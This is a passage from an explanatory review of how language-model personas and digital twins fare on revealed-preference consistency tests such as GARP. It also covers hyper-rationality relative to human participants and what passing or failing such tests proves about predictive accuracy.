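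The model's written reasoning suggests why this happens. In one example, the persona was angry and the choice was between $20 and $30. The model reasoned about which answer would display anger and finally answered "Indifferent", though an angry person would presumably still take the $30.

Tak and colleagues also added an emotional signal directly to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The resulting changes in risk-taking were more gradual and closer to what psychologists find in people, but less reliable.

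### Personas with extreme or inaccurate tastes

Larger models can also exaggerate a persona, and the exaggerated trait need not be an emotion. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) had models choose hotel rooms as a student or a business traveler. The student persona wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the cheapest room every time. Choosing by price alone is perfectly transitive, but it made the simulation useless for estimating how much a guest would pay for features such as a view, which was its purpose. A real student with little money might still pay a few dollars more for a much better room. The problem did not occur with the business traveler.

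*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely personas' attitudes to risk matched what people would expect of them. The models made reasonable decisions in simple situations tailored to the persona, but did worse in more complex economic tasks. Further training with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, improved the results for parameters related to losses. Expectations are an imperfect standard, though, because a model could match them by exaggerating a stereotype, such as the cautious retiree.

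Training can also set a model's risk aversion precisely. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a small Llama model to choose portfolios with a risk aversion of 0.0045, on a scale where zero means caring only about the expected return. They measured 0.00456 on portfolios that the model hadn't seen in training. Its choices were transitive in about 96% of the chains they scored. The target preference was invented rather than taken from a real person, but the method offers finer control than a sentence describing a frightened investor or a thrifty student.

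### Consistency from one question to another

GARP tests usually check one kind of choice at a time. A simulated person can pass a test of grocery choices and a test of investment choices but still behave like a different person in each. Researchers who use one persona for several tasks therefore need to know whether its preferences carry over between them.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' answers about the same preference agree when the question is asked in different ways. Ford and colleagues gave models a description of what a person wants and asked them to put dollar values on that person's preferences. If a model's answers imply that someone would pay $6 for coffee and $4 for fruit, the person should be willing to pay $2 to exchange the fruit for the coffee. They found that no single utility function could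 faithfully reproduce the models' answers. Asking only for prices, or only about exchanges, could hide this inconsistency.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared personas' preferences across a wider range of situations. They wrote 24 personas that put different weights on their own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. Each persona completed 15 standard preference measures and played three games in which individual and collective interests conflict, such as sharing a limited resource.

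A player who takes too much from a shared resource in a game may be selfish, or may care about others but fail to plan ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with several sources of error, including short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move, and random lapses. This method predicted new choices better than assuming that the model always planned optimally.

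The estimated preferences broadly followed the personas, but the exact weights differed between models and between games. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, but estimates from the standard preference measures did not consistently predict behavior in the games. A persona may therefore put the environment first in a questionnaire, with perfectly consistent answers, and still exhaust a shared resource when conserving it costs money.

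## Can a simulation fail by being more rational than the people it stands for?

A simulation that answers every question correctly will misrepresent people who often get them wrong. If 30% of people find the best strategy in a puzzle and every simulated person does, the simulation is wrong about 70% of the people. GPT-3.5's near-perfect CCEI scores may be a sign of this problem, known as hyper-rationality. Digital twins provide better evidence, because researchers can compare each twin's answers with those of the person it represents.

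### Nineteen studies of the same twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 studies and published their plans for each before collecting the data. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. In total, 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel took part. Each person's digital twin was GPT-4.1, which was given that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and then completed the same new surveys as the person.

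| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the answer scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 for a person who answered 5 scores 0.833. Random answers score 0.629, so 0.748 is only 0.119 better than chance. Giving the model 500 answers about a person raised accuracy by only 0.014 over giving it no information about that person.

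The correlation improved more because it depends on whether the twins put people in the right order. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. Given their full profiles, it might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but together they show who feels less in control.

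The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. These results cover all the studies, only some of which bear on rationality. In every study, the model was explicitly told to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

### Right answers that people don't give

In one study, 400 people tried to choose the correct meaning of hotel, ticket and credit-card fees from four options. They were right 51.75% of the time, while the language-model twins simulating them were right 99.88% of the time. Because the twins were almost always right, they would have matched people's answers on only about half of the questions.

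The twins may have scored nearly perfectly because they copied some of the answers. Participants saw the correct definition after each answer, and each twin received its person's whole survey in one prompt, which may have included this feedback. On the fairness of the fees, where there was nothing to look up, the twins' average rating was almost identical to people's (3.27 and 3.28 on a seven-point scale), but the twins' ratings varied only half as much as people's.

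Another study gave 1,323 people and their twins a problem that called for a rough estimate from incomplete information. All but one of the twins chose to estimate, compared with 59.4% of the people. In a second task, which asked why a company was struggling, 99.8% of twins interpreted the data instead of just summarizing it, compared with 71.5% of people. The researchers judged the answers by what they consider good managerial thinking, which is a less clear-cut standard than the definition of a fee.

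Peng and colleagues also count strategic use of Netflix as a sign of hyper-rationality. They found that 99.5% of the twins reported using the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button to influence Netflix's recommendations, compared with 54.3% of people. But not using the buttons this way may also be rational if a person has better uses for their time. The twins were also more likely than people to report "liking" Netflix content under social pressure (14% compared with 4%), which doesn't suggest hyper-rationality.

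Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from the same panel with six other models and found clearer examples, including one that involves probability matching. Suppose a die has four green faces and two red ones, and someone has to guess the color of each roll. The best strategy is to always guess green, which is right 67% of the time. Many people instead guess red on a third of the rolls, to match the die, and are right only 56% of the time. On a problem of this type, every model chose the best strategy, but only 30% of people did.

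Zhang and Ma also looked at anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. The task was to estimate the number of countries in Africa. With three of the models, between 93% and nearly 100% of the twins gave the correct number, 54, so the anchor could have little effect on their answers.

### Do the twins break fewer axioms?

None of these questions tests an axiom of choice. A shopper can satisfy GARP without knowing what a resort fee is, or fail it despite having a degree in statistics. Of the experiments by Peng and colleagues, the one on the attraction effect comes closest to testing an axiom. In it, 501 people chose between products such as printers, described by price and quality. Some menus had two products, and others added a third that was plainly worse than one of the original two (the target).

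People chose the target more often when the inferior product was on the menu. No random utility model allows this, because if everyone picks the product they rank highest, adding a product cannot bring the target new customers. The twins showed no such increase, so a random utility test would have rejected the people's choices and accepted the twins'. The contrast may be partly an artifact, though, because the twins already chose the target much more often than people did, which left less room for an increase.

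The researchers report that the twins also failed to show the compromise effect, in which a product gains customers when a new option makes it look like the middle choice. This effect doesn't distinguish the twins from people, because the human participants as a group didn't show it either. Only those who took longer than average to choose did.

Defaults test a looser kind of consistency, which requires the same choice from the same options however a form presents them. In two tasks, 600 people and their twins said whether they would keep or change an option already selected for them. The table converts the researchers' estimates into odds, the chance of ending up with an option divided by the chance of not getting it. A value of 1 means the default had no effect.

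| Effect of the default on the odds | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Green energy supplier | × 2.7 | × 1.3 (not significant) |
| Organ donation | × 1.2 (not significant) | × 6.3 |

The twins were less biased than people on green energy but much more biased on organ donation. The researchers had changed the company names in the green energy task, but the organ donation task copied the wording of a famous experiment. They suspect the model had learned that experiment's result from its training text and reproduced it.

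Something similar happened with misinformation. Earlier research had found that asking people to think about accuracy strengthens their preference for sharing true news over false news. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,003 people and new, entertaining headlines. The accuracy prompt widened the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines by a negligible 0.05 points on a six-point scale. It widened the twins' gap by 0.61 points, as the earlier research would predict.

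Copying the literature can't explain everything. Zhang and Ma also used classic tasks, in 16 experiments on well-known biases, and five of their six models reproduced the human result in only 5 to 7 of them. If familiar wording were enough to produce the bias, these models should have reproduced the human results much more often.

A simulation can also lack a human bias without being rational. People often continue with a bad plan because they have already paid for it, while a rational chooser would ignore money that is gone. All but one of the models showed the reverse of this sunk-cost effect. Past spending still influenced their answers, so these twins resembled neither people nor rational choosers.

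About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in a scenario designed to reveal a bias against taking action. In the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused it. The twins may have weighed the risks carefully, but a model trained to give sound health advice might also favor vaccination without weighing them.

### Managers who never change their minds

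The operations experiments that Zhang and colleagues repeated have an advantage over bias tasks because researchers can calculate the best decision. Zhang and colleagues describe the models as more rational than people on average in the experiments with a single decision maker, because the models' decisions were closer to the optimum. One of these experiments, on forecasting demand, only partly supports that claim.

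A forecaster has to decide how far to adjust after each error:

> new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual demand − old forecast)

With stable demand, errors are pure noise and the best α is 0. In the unstable condition, most changes last, so the best α is 0.94. The last column adds up the distances from these two benchmarks:

| | α, stable demand | α, unstable demand | Total distance from the best α |
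|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

When demand was stable, all four models were closer to the optimum than people were, but when it was unstable, the models fell well short and people were almost perfect. The models reacted less to new information than people did in both conditions, which helps only when demand is stable. Across both conditions combined, only LLaMA 70B did better than people.

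The prompts also instructed the models to maximize profit and deliberately gave no hint of human failings. The models may therefore have come close to the optimum in other experiments partly because they were following instructions.

The clearer difference was in how much decisions varied. Human managers keep adjusting their orders after good and bad days, even when demand is random and yesterday's sales don't help predict today's. When Zhang and colleagues had LLaMA 70B write out its reasoning, it often responded to uncertainty by choosing a quantity and sticking to it. The more its reasoning justified repeating the same decision, the further its answers tended to be from the human distribution, especially in their spread. The researchers call this "excessive consistency". Such consistency needn't be rational in any stronger sense, since a manager can order the same wrong amount every day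 for 25 days.

### Why the models don't make human mistakes

A model that has learned how many countries there are in Africa can't easily answer a survey as if it hadn't. Peng and colleagues compare this to the curse of knowledge, the difficulty experts have imagining not knowing something. They suspect that hyper-rationality comes mainly from the underlying model, because personal information changes its answers too little. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed on average by 0.252 from their humans' answers, but by only 0.175 from those of a model given no information about the person.

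If so, how developers train the underlying model matters. Developers first pretrain most models on a huge amount of text, then post-train them with examples and human feedback so that they follow instructions and give helpful answers. Post-training rewards correct answers, which might remove human errors that the model picked up from ordinary text. But it also uses human judgments, and Zhang and colleagues credit post-training with helping their models reproduce the direction of human biases.

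Their experiments can't isolate the effect of post-training, because all 11 of their models had been through it. To do that, researchers would need to give the same tasks to a model before and after post-training.

Researchers can switch written reasoning on and off more easily. Tak and colleagues found that it made models comply more often with the axioms of expected utility. Zhang and colleagues tested it in an inventory experiment, where people order more stock when they pay for it themselves than when customers finance it. When the prompt asked for an explanation first, the average simulated order rose from 9.2 to 10.0 widgets for self-financed stock and from 7.9 to 9.5 for customer-financed stock. Both averages moved closer to people's, but the gap between them, which is the bias the experiment was meant to capture, shrank from about 1.3 widgets to 0.5.

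### Sensible answers that don't add up to a person

So far, the simulated people have mostly been too consistent. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) found too little consistency between what simulated people said in a survey and how they behaved in conversation.

They gave each simulated person an age, gender, education and home region, and in some cases an instruction to take a side. A short survey then measured the person's opinion on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and how open they were to changing their mind. Finally, the researchers paired simulated people to discuss the topic, and another language model rated how far they agreed on a scale from 1 to 5. Nine small open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, took six tests:

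| What theories of human behavior predict | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| People with similar opinions agree more | 5 of 9 |
| More open-minded people agree more | 7 of 9 |
| Taking a firm stance increases agreement between allies and reduces it between opponents | 1 of 9 |
| Shared dislike unites people as much as shared liking | 0 of 9 |
| When opinions match, agreement doesn't depend on how divisive the topic is | 0 of 9 |
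| Closed-minded opponents agree least of all | 1 of 9 |

The simple patterns mostly held. With Gemma-3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same opinion to 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends of the scale. But two people who both strongly supported something reached 4.8, while two who both strongly opposed it reached only about 2.6. Among pairs at opposite ends of the scale, the least open-minded agreed the most. Each conversation was fluent and in character, so the researchers could see these contradictions only by comparing the conversations with the surveys.

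Mooney and colleagues took the expected results from theories of persuasion and group discussion, which real people might not follow either. Some of the tests are also very demanding. A simulation passes the one on divisive topics only if there is no detectable difference between topics, and a large enough sample will almost always reveal a difference, however small, although the differences here reached 0.71 points. The model that rated the conversations might also have rated shared hostility to a topic as disagreement between the speakers.

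Larger models can contradict themselves in similar ways. In the study of recommendation systems by Peng and colleagues, most of the 234 people asked about TikTok used it for at least a few hours a month. Of their twins, 51.3% answered that they never used TikTok, and 95.7% answered that they scrolled faster or changed their behavior in other ways when it showed them something unwelcome. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the twins gave both answers, which contradict each other unless the twins treated the second question as hypothetical.

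A simulation can be too consistent within one task and still be incoherent across tasks. In a budget choice or a forecast, the prompt contains everything the model needs to work out a good answer, and the model can apply the same rule every time. Only the persona links the model's survey answers to what it says in conversation, and the model has to interpret that persona afresh for each task. For example, a simulated shopper who always splits his money equally between coffee and fruit will pass a GARP test even if he says in an interview that he can't stand coffee.

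A simulated person should be as coherent across tasks as real people are. In the study of estimation, people's ratings of their own analytical and intuitive skills did not significantly predict whether they attempted an estimate. Chinese customers' consistency in an experiment didn't predict their consistency in the supermarket either. A simulated person who behaved the same way everywhere could therefore also be wrong.

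### Putting the mistakes back

Hyper-rationality might be a fault of particular prompts and models that better methods will remove. Some evidence supports this. Zhang and Ma found that DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 bias results, compared with 7 for two earlier DeepSeek models. It was also the only model whose sunk-cost effect went in the same direction as in people. So language models don't inevitably lack these biases, though it isn't clear why V4-Flash showed more of them.

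Asking models to make mistakes has worked less well. The twins that defined 99.88% of the fees correctly were told to allow for human limitations, and each profile included the person's answers to 85 questions on cognitive abilities and 48 from experiments on biases.

More information does help with some questions. Zhang and Ma's twins predicted personality best when they had full profiles, and almost as well with just the items most closely related to personality. But the profiles may not contain enough information for the mega-study's broader range of questions. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same profiles and up to 650 people's answers to each new question. Its predictions still correlated with people's answers at less than 0.29.

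Neither of the two fine-tuned models the researchers tried was better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1, though fine-tuning ought to be more powerful because it changes the model itself. One was a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's earlier data, and the other was Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had trained to predict human behavior. Centaur may have done worse because of its older base model or the unfamiliar format of the surveys, so this isn't strong evidence against fine-tuning in general. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to a chosen level of risk aversion, but a preference like that is easier to specify than a tendency to make particular mistakes.

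An easier approach is to make the answers more random. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the temperature and related settings of Qwen 32B, which brought its distribution of answers between 12% and 76% closer to people's, depending on the experiment. The best settings differed between experiments, and they found them by comparing the results with human data. At temperatures above 1.5, the model often failed to produce a usable answer.

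Adding randomness to a simulation can reproduce how many people make a mistake without predicting which people make it. In the probability-matching problem, 30% of people chose the best strategy. Suppose we treat all the other strategies as one. If every twin chooses the best strategy, 30% of them match their humans. If a random 30% of twins choose it, the simulated population has the right share of mistakes, but only 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%, of twins match their humans. Predicting that everybody will get it wrong would match 70%. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues getting their best correlation with individuals, 0.232, by lowering the temperature to zero, while Zhang and colleagues generally got more realistic distributions by raising it.

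Correcting the answers afterwards runs into the same conflict. Zhang and Ma tried adjusting the twins' answers to personality questions so that the twins used each point on the scale as often as people did. This consistently weakened the correlation between individual twins and their humans. A regression that used real answers from a quarter or half of the sample worked better, reducing the errors in the twins' personality scores and making the relationships between traits more realistic.

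## What can passing or failing a consistency test prove about prediction?

A simulation can pass a consistency test perfectly and still get every prediction wrong. Suppose a shopper always spends 80% of her budget on coffee and the rest on fruit, while a simulation of her always spends half on each. If a bag of coffee and a box of fruit each cost $1 and the budget is $100, she buys 80 bags and 20 boxes, but the simulation predicts 50 of each. Spending fixed shares of the budget satisfies GARP at any prices, so the shopper and the simulation both have a CCEI of 1. Yet the simulation underestimates her spending on coffee by 30% of the budget every time.

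Asking the simulation more questions doesn't help, because it would keep passing. Andrews points out that the test is exhaustive, so once a model passes, no further test of the same answers could show that it is irrational. Some utility function therefore fits the answers, but it needn't resemble the shopper's.

Failing doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong either. The shopper described earlier bought mostly fruit when fruit was expensive and mostly coffee when coffee was expensive, and so had a CCEI of 0.8. A simulation that predicted both baskets exactly would also score 0.8, and could raise its score only by changing a correct prediction.

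In some experiments, most people are inconsistent. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data on 154 people who each made 50 choices about how to divide a budget among three assets. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870. A researcher who had an exact copy of each participant and discarded every copy that failed GARP would discard 134 perfect simulations. The researcher would still keep a rule that always puts a third of the money into each asset, because that rule satisfies GARP.

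In that experiment, the mechanical rule is nearly eight times as likely to pass as an exact copy of a randomly chosen participant. If those were the only two candidates, a pass would be evidence for the mechanical rule. If the alternative to the exact copy were instead a simulation that answers at random, a pass would be evidence for the copy, because random answers would almost certainly fail over 50 budgets.

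### A lower limit on wrong predictions

We can use consistency scores to prove that some predictions are wrong if we know both the person's score and the simulation's. Suppose that both choose from the same T menus, each a short list of options. Let m be the size of the largest consistent set of the person's choices, and let n be the corresponding size for the simulation. (Dividing either by T gives the Houtman-Maks index.) Let w be the number of menus on which their choices differ.

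Start with the simulation's n consistent choices and cross out the ones that don't match the person's. This removes at most w choices and leaves at least n − w. What remains is consistent, because a ranking that explains a set of choices also explains any part of the set. These are also choices that the person made, so the person's largest consistent set must have at least n − w members. In other words, m ≥ n − w, so w ≥ n − m. Swapping the roles of the person and the simulation gives w ≥ m − n, and therefore

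> number of wrong predictions ≥ |m − n|

If the person scores 20 on 25 menus and the simulation scores 25, at least 5 of the simulation's predictions are wrong. Its accuracy therefore can't be higher than 80%, however much data about the person it was given.

This limit can't be tightened without more information. Suppose a simulation chooses from all 25 menus using a ranking that explains 20 of the person's choices. The simulation is perfectly consistent and matches the person exactly 20 times.

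Equal consistency scores do not prove that a simulation can predict a person's choices. If the person and the simulation both score 25 but rank the options in opposite orders, the simulation will mispredict the person's choice from every two-option menu. Two scores of 20 don't prove it either, because the simulation may be making different mistakes from the person.

This result is less useful because it requires the person's score, and a researcher who has the person's choices from the same menus can simply count the wrong predictions. But the minimum number of errors can also be calculated from average scores, which researchers may have even without the individual choices. If a group of people scores 20 on average and their digital twins score 24, the twins get at least 4 menus in 25 wrong on average. For many individuals, however, the minimum will be zero. Most of the undergraduates in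 the snack experiment by Harbaugh and colleagues had no violations, so a perfectly consistent simulation of one of these students would have the same score as the student.

A difference in CCEI scores proves only that at least one prediction is wrong. Echenique's Alice has a CCEI of 0.8 because of her single Jekyll period. A simulation that predicts Hyde in every period scores 1, so one wrong prediction produces a large difference in scores. When people can divide a budget as finely as they like, that prediction might be off by only a few cents.

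### Pooling real choices with predictions

A consistency test can reveal more if it includes some of the person's real choices. The method comes from *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982), which shows how to forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. To apply it to a simulation, a researcher combines the person's past purchases with the simulation's predictions and tests whether the whole set satisfies GARP, as if one person had made all the choices.

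Suppose coffee costs $1 a bag, fruit costs $2 a box, and a shopper with $10 buys 6 bags of coffee and 2 boxes of fruit. The price of fruit then falls to $1, and the shopper has $9 to spend. A simulation predicts that the shopper will buy 8½ bags of coffee and half a box of fruit.

| | Cost of the real basket (6, 2) | Cost of the predicted basket (8½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices (1, 2) | **$10, bought** | $9.50 |
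| New prices (1, 1) | $8 | **$9, predicted** |

Each basket cost more than the other when it was chosen, so the two choices violate GARP. More generally, the old basket now costs only $8, so a consistent shopper's new basket must have been unaffordable at the old prices. A basket with y boxes of fruit and 9 − y bags of coffee would have cost 9 + y dollars, which is more than $10 only if y is greater than 1, so GARP requires more than one box of fruit.

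This joint test can detect wrong tastes as well as inconsistent ones. A simulation that always spent 94% of its money on coffee would be consistent by itself, but its prediction would fail here. However, any prediction from just over one box of fruit to nine would still pass, and that range covers eight ninths of the budget line.

*Mutually Consistent Revealed Preference Demand Predictions* (Adams, 2019) notes that economists often criticize these ranges as too wide to be useful, but their width depends on the budgets. In one of its examples, with quantities and budgets multiplied by ten, a shopper with $10 buys (3, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 3) at prices (1, 2). If the prices change to (1.5, 1.2), the shopper must buy between about 2.2 and 4.4 units of the first good to stay consistent. That range covers only a third of the budget line.

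A pass should count for more when a smaller share of the budget line would pass the test. Crawford and De Rock describe a measure by the economist Reinhard Selten that takes the share of observations that pass and subtracts the share of all possible choices that would have passed. A pass in the coffee example scores 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11, while a pass in the example from Adams scores 0.67. Predictions picked at random from the budget line would average zero in both examples.

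The joint test is weakest for a simple price rise, one of the main things companies want to simulate. Suppose coffee becomes more expensive while the price of fruit and the budget stay the same. Any basket the shopper can buy now was also affordable before, and the old basket is now too expensive if it contained any coffee. So the old and new choices can't contradict each other. A researcher who had only the old purchase would have to accept any prediction, even that the shopper will now spend the whole budget on coffee.

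Changing the budget as well as the price can make the test useful. The shopper bought 80 bags of coffee and 20 boxes of fruit with $100, and the simulation always spends half the budget on each. If coffee falls to 50 cents and the budget stays at $100, the simulation predicts 100 bags and 50 boxes and passes the test. If the budget also falls to $64, it predicts 64 bags and 32 boxes. The shopper's old basket would now cost $60, and the predicted basket would have cost $96 when the shopper had $100. Each basket was affordable when the other was chosen, so the joint test fails, although the simulation and the shopper each pass alone.

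When a simulation makes several predictions, the researcher has to test them together. In the example from Adams, a simulation might predict (4, 3⅓) at prices (1.5, 1.2) and (3⅓, 4) at prices (1.2, 1.5). Each prediction alone fits the shopper's two past purchases. But at the prices where the simulated shopper spends $10 on one basket, the other would cost only $9.80, so the predictions contradict each other. Adams provides a method for the difficult computing problem of finding every combination of predictions that GARP allows. Checking one simulation's predictions takes only an ordinary GARP test.

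### What the joint test proves

Choices from two people with different tastes often pass the joint test. In *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, Seror (2025) simulated shoppers who spent fixed shares of their money on two goods, some spending 20% on the first good and others 80%. When one choice from each type of shopper was tested together, the pair violated GARP less than 9% of the time.

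Seror found a similar result in real grocery data covering 26 months of purchases by 480 American households. One month's choice from one household and one month's choice from another were jointly consistent 99% of the time on average. So a joint test of one real purchase and one prediction would probably not reveal that a digital twin represented the wrong household.

More choices make the test stricter. Only 7% of the household pairs had no contradictions between any of their months. Seror repeatedly drew one choice from every household and sorted the households into groups whose pooled choices satisfied GARP. Two households were in the same group only 37% of the time, because contradictions could now arise through other households' choices. Seror applied the same method to 686 people choosing between gambles, replacing GARP with a suitable consistency condition. Two people shared a group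 at most 62% of the time with one choice each, and at most 6% of the time with ten.

In theory, a simulation that passed a joint test on a very large and varied set of budgets could be only slightly wrong. Gauthier and colleagues draw on a 1977 result by Andreu Mas-Colell, which shows that if a person's choices come from a stable and well-behaved preference, any other preference that fits those choices gets closer to the true one as the number of choices grows. But a researcher with that much data about a person could probably predict their choices without a language model.

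Stronger assumptions can also narrow the range of possible predictions. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) studies preferences that stay the same under certain changes to the options. Assuming this invariance lets past choices determine some comparisons that chains of revealed preferences alone would leave open.

For example, we might assume that the shopper's proportions of coffee and fruit depend on prices but not on income. The shopper bought three bags of coffee for every box of fruit when fruit cost twice as much as coffee. Now that the prices are equal, they should buy at least one box for every three bags, which means at least 2¼ boxes with $9. That leaves three quarters of the budget line as possible choices, instead of eight ninths without the assumption. This narrower prediction is reliable only if the assumption holds, and many people buy different proportions of things when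 they have more money.

A failed joint test is more conclusive, provided the person is consistent. If one ranking would fit all their real choices on the old and new budgets, a failure proves that at least one prediction is wrong. But most participants in the experiment that Aguiar and Kashaev used violated GARP in their observed choices alone, so the joint test would fail for them whatever the simulation predicted.

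The usual remedy is to tolerate small violations, as with the CCEI, but in the coffee example this can let every prediction pass. Suppose we allow the shopper to be as inconsistent as the average participant, who had a CCEI of 0.87. Choosing a $9 basket then reveals a preference only over baskets that cost up to $7.83. The old basket costs $8, so the two choices can no longer contradict each other.

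| Assumption about the shopper | Boxes of fruit required | Share of the budget line left open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies GARP | More than 1 | 8/9 |
| Satisfies GARP, and proportions don't depend on income | At least 2¼ | 3/4 |
| Approximately satisfies GARP (CCEI of at least 0.87) | Any number | All |

### Why GARP is not like conservation of energy

People don't always obey GARP, so a simulated shopper who violates it could still accurately simulate somebody. By contrast, violating conservation of energy would show that a simulated pendulum is inaccurate, because every real pendulum obeys that law.

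The budget is the closest thing to a conservation law in these experiments. If the bus driver has $24 and cannot borrow, a simulation in which he spends $30 is wrong, and we can know this without any human data. But satisfying this rule doesn't make the predictions good. Aguiar and Kashaev included a benchmark that picked baskets at random but always spent exactly the right amount. When it predicted each person's next choice, its baskets were an average distance of 31.5 from the real ones. The average was 20.5 for Chronos-2, a general forecasting model from Amazon with no special training for the task.

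A GARP test can still detect a simulation that is far less consistent than people are. Wen's biotechnology persona, for example, scored far below the average in any of the human studies that Chen and colleagues collected. Unless a computing error explains it, a score that low is good evidence that the persona doesn't choose as people do. But used this way, the test requires measurements of real people. The same measurements could also be evidence against a simulated population in which everybody scores exactly 1.

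### Rules that people follow more reliably

A better substitute for a conservation law would be an axiom that people almost never break. The most promising candidate is dominance, which says that people should reject an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For example, nobody should choose a 50% chance of $10 over a 50% chance of $12. People can follow this rule by making one comparison, without weighing advantages against disadvantages, whereas GARP requires them to be consistent across dozens of separate decisions.

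People follow the rule reliably only when the dominance is obvious. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1986, every participant rejected a dominated gamble when the two gambles were easy to compare. When the researchers hid the dominance by combining some outcomes, most participants chose the worse gamble.

Dominance can also be hard to see in budget choices. In the Dutch investment experiment by Choi and colleagues, someone who put more into the account with the worse exchange rate could have swapped the two amounts and had the same chance of winning each for less money. Such choices help explain why the average CCEI fell when the researchers added everyone's mirror-image choices to the test. A simulated investor who makes this mistake may therefore be realistic, but one who prefers a 50% chance of $10 to the same chance of $12 probably isn't.

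Violations of obvious dominance can put a lower limit on the share of predictions that are wrong. Suppose 1% of people choose a plainly worse option, perhaps through carelessness, and 20% of their digital twins do. Then at least 19% of the twins are wrong. If we're confident from earlier experiments that the human rate is close to zero, we can reach nearly the same conclusion without asking these particular people.

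We learn much less from a pass, for the same reason. Almost any sensible simulation would reject the worse gamble, including simulations of people with very different tastes. Dominance also doesn't determine how someone will trade coffee against fruit, or a larger prize against a better chance of winning, and researchers usually want to predict choices like these.

Some useful regularities aren't axioms of rational choice. One is that people usually buy less of something when its price rises. GARP doesn't require this, so a consistency test could miss the error that Gui and Toubia found in their simulated grocery shoppers. For a company setting prices, checking whether demand falls as price rises is probably more useful than testing GARP.

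### Do people have stable preferences at all?

A deeper objection is that consistency tests wrongly assume a person has one lasting set of preferences, which each choice partly reveals. People may instead form their preferences while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. The attraction effect supports this view because no fixed ranking of the printers can explain it. An accurate simulation would have to reproduce the effect. Andrews notes that some researchers also doubt whether rational-choice models suit language models.

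A shopper with stable preferences may fail a consistency test because the data are incomplete. Crawford and De Rock describe Varian's 1988 proof that if researchers lack either the prices or the quantities of one good, they can always fill in values that make the shopper consistent. Shopping records nearly always leave something out, such as restaurant meals or food already in the cupboard. This explanation works less well for laboratory experiments, where participants see all the prices and options.

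The person may also not be choosing alone. The bus driver from Ohio is married with two children, and his shopping probably reflects his wife's preferences as well as his own. Crawford and De Rock describe tests for households whose members have different preferences but decide efficiently, so that no member could be better off without another being worse off. According to work they cite, economists can in principle derive tests for a very wide range of models in which people pursue some goal. But a model that allows more kinds of behavior usually rules out fewer predictions.

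How much this objection matters depends on what the researcher wants to prove. The joint test can show that a prediction is wrong only if the person's preferences stay the same between the real choices and the predicted ones. The lower limit on wrong predictions holds even if the person has no preferences, because its proof only counts matching choices. If a person's choices depend on how each menu looks, and at most 20 of their 25 choices are consistent with one another, a perfectly consistent simulation will get at least five of the 25 wrong.

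## Does consistency go with predictive accuracy in the data?

Consistency can't guarantee accuracy, but the two might still go together in practice. Consistent people might be easier to predict, or consistent simulations might be better at predicting. Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. Suppose Ann always spends half her money on coffee. Almost any forecaster who watches her for a few weeks will predict her well. Now suppose Ben's shopping is erratic, and we have two simulations of him, one more consistent than the other. We can't learn from Ann's case which simulation will predict Ben better.

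### Predicting consistent people

Aguiar and Kashaev measured consistency and predictability for the 154 people in their three-asset data. They gave a forecasting model the first 35 of each person's 50 choices and had it predict later ones from the new prices. Each person got a score based on the distance between the predicted and real baskets, with 1 meaning perfect predictions. If the model predicts (10, 10, 10) and the person buys (13, 14, 10), the distance is √(3² + 4² + 0²), or 5. The size of the real basket, measured the same way, is about 21.6, so the score is 1 − 5/21.6, or 0.77.

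Across ten predicted choices, the correlation between people's scores and their CCEI was 0.456. More consistent people tended to be easier to predict, but differences in the CCEI accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores. The 20 people who satisfied GARP had an average score of 0.723, compared with 0.688 for everyone else. Aguiar and Kashaev conclude that the CCEI doesn't reliably indicate whose choices the model will predict well.

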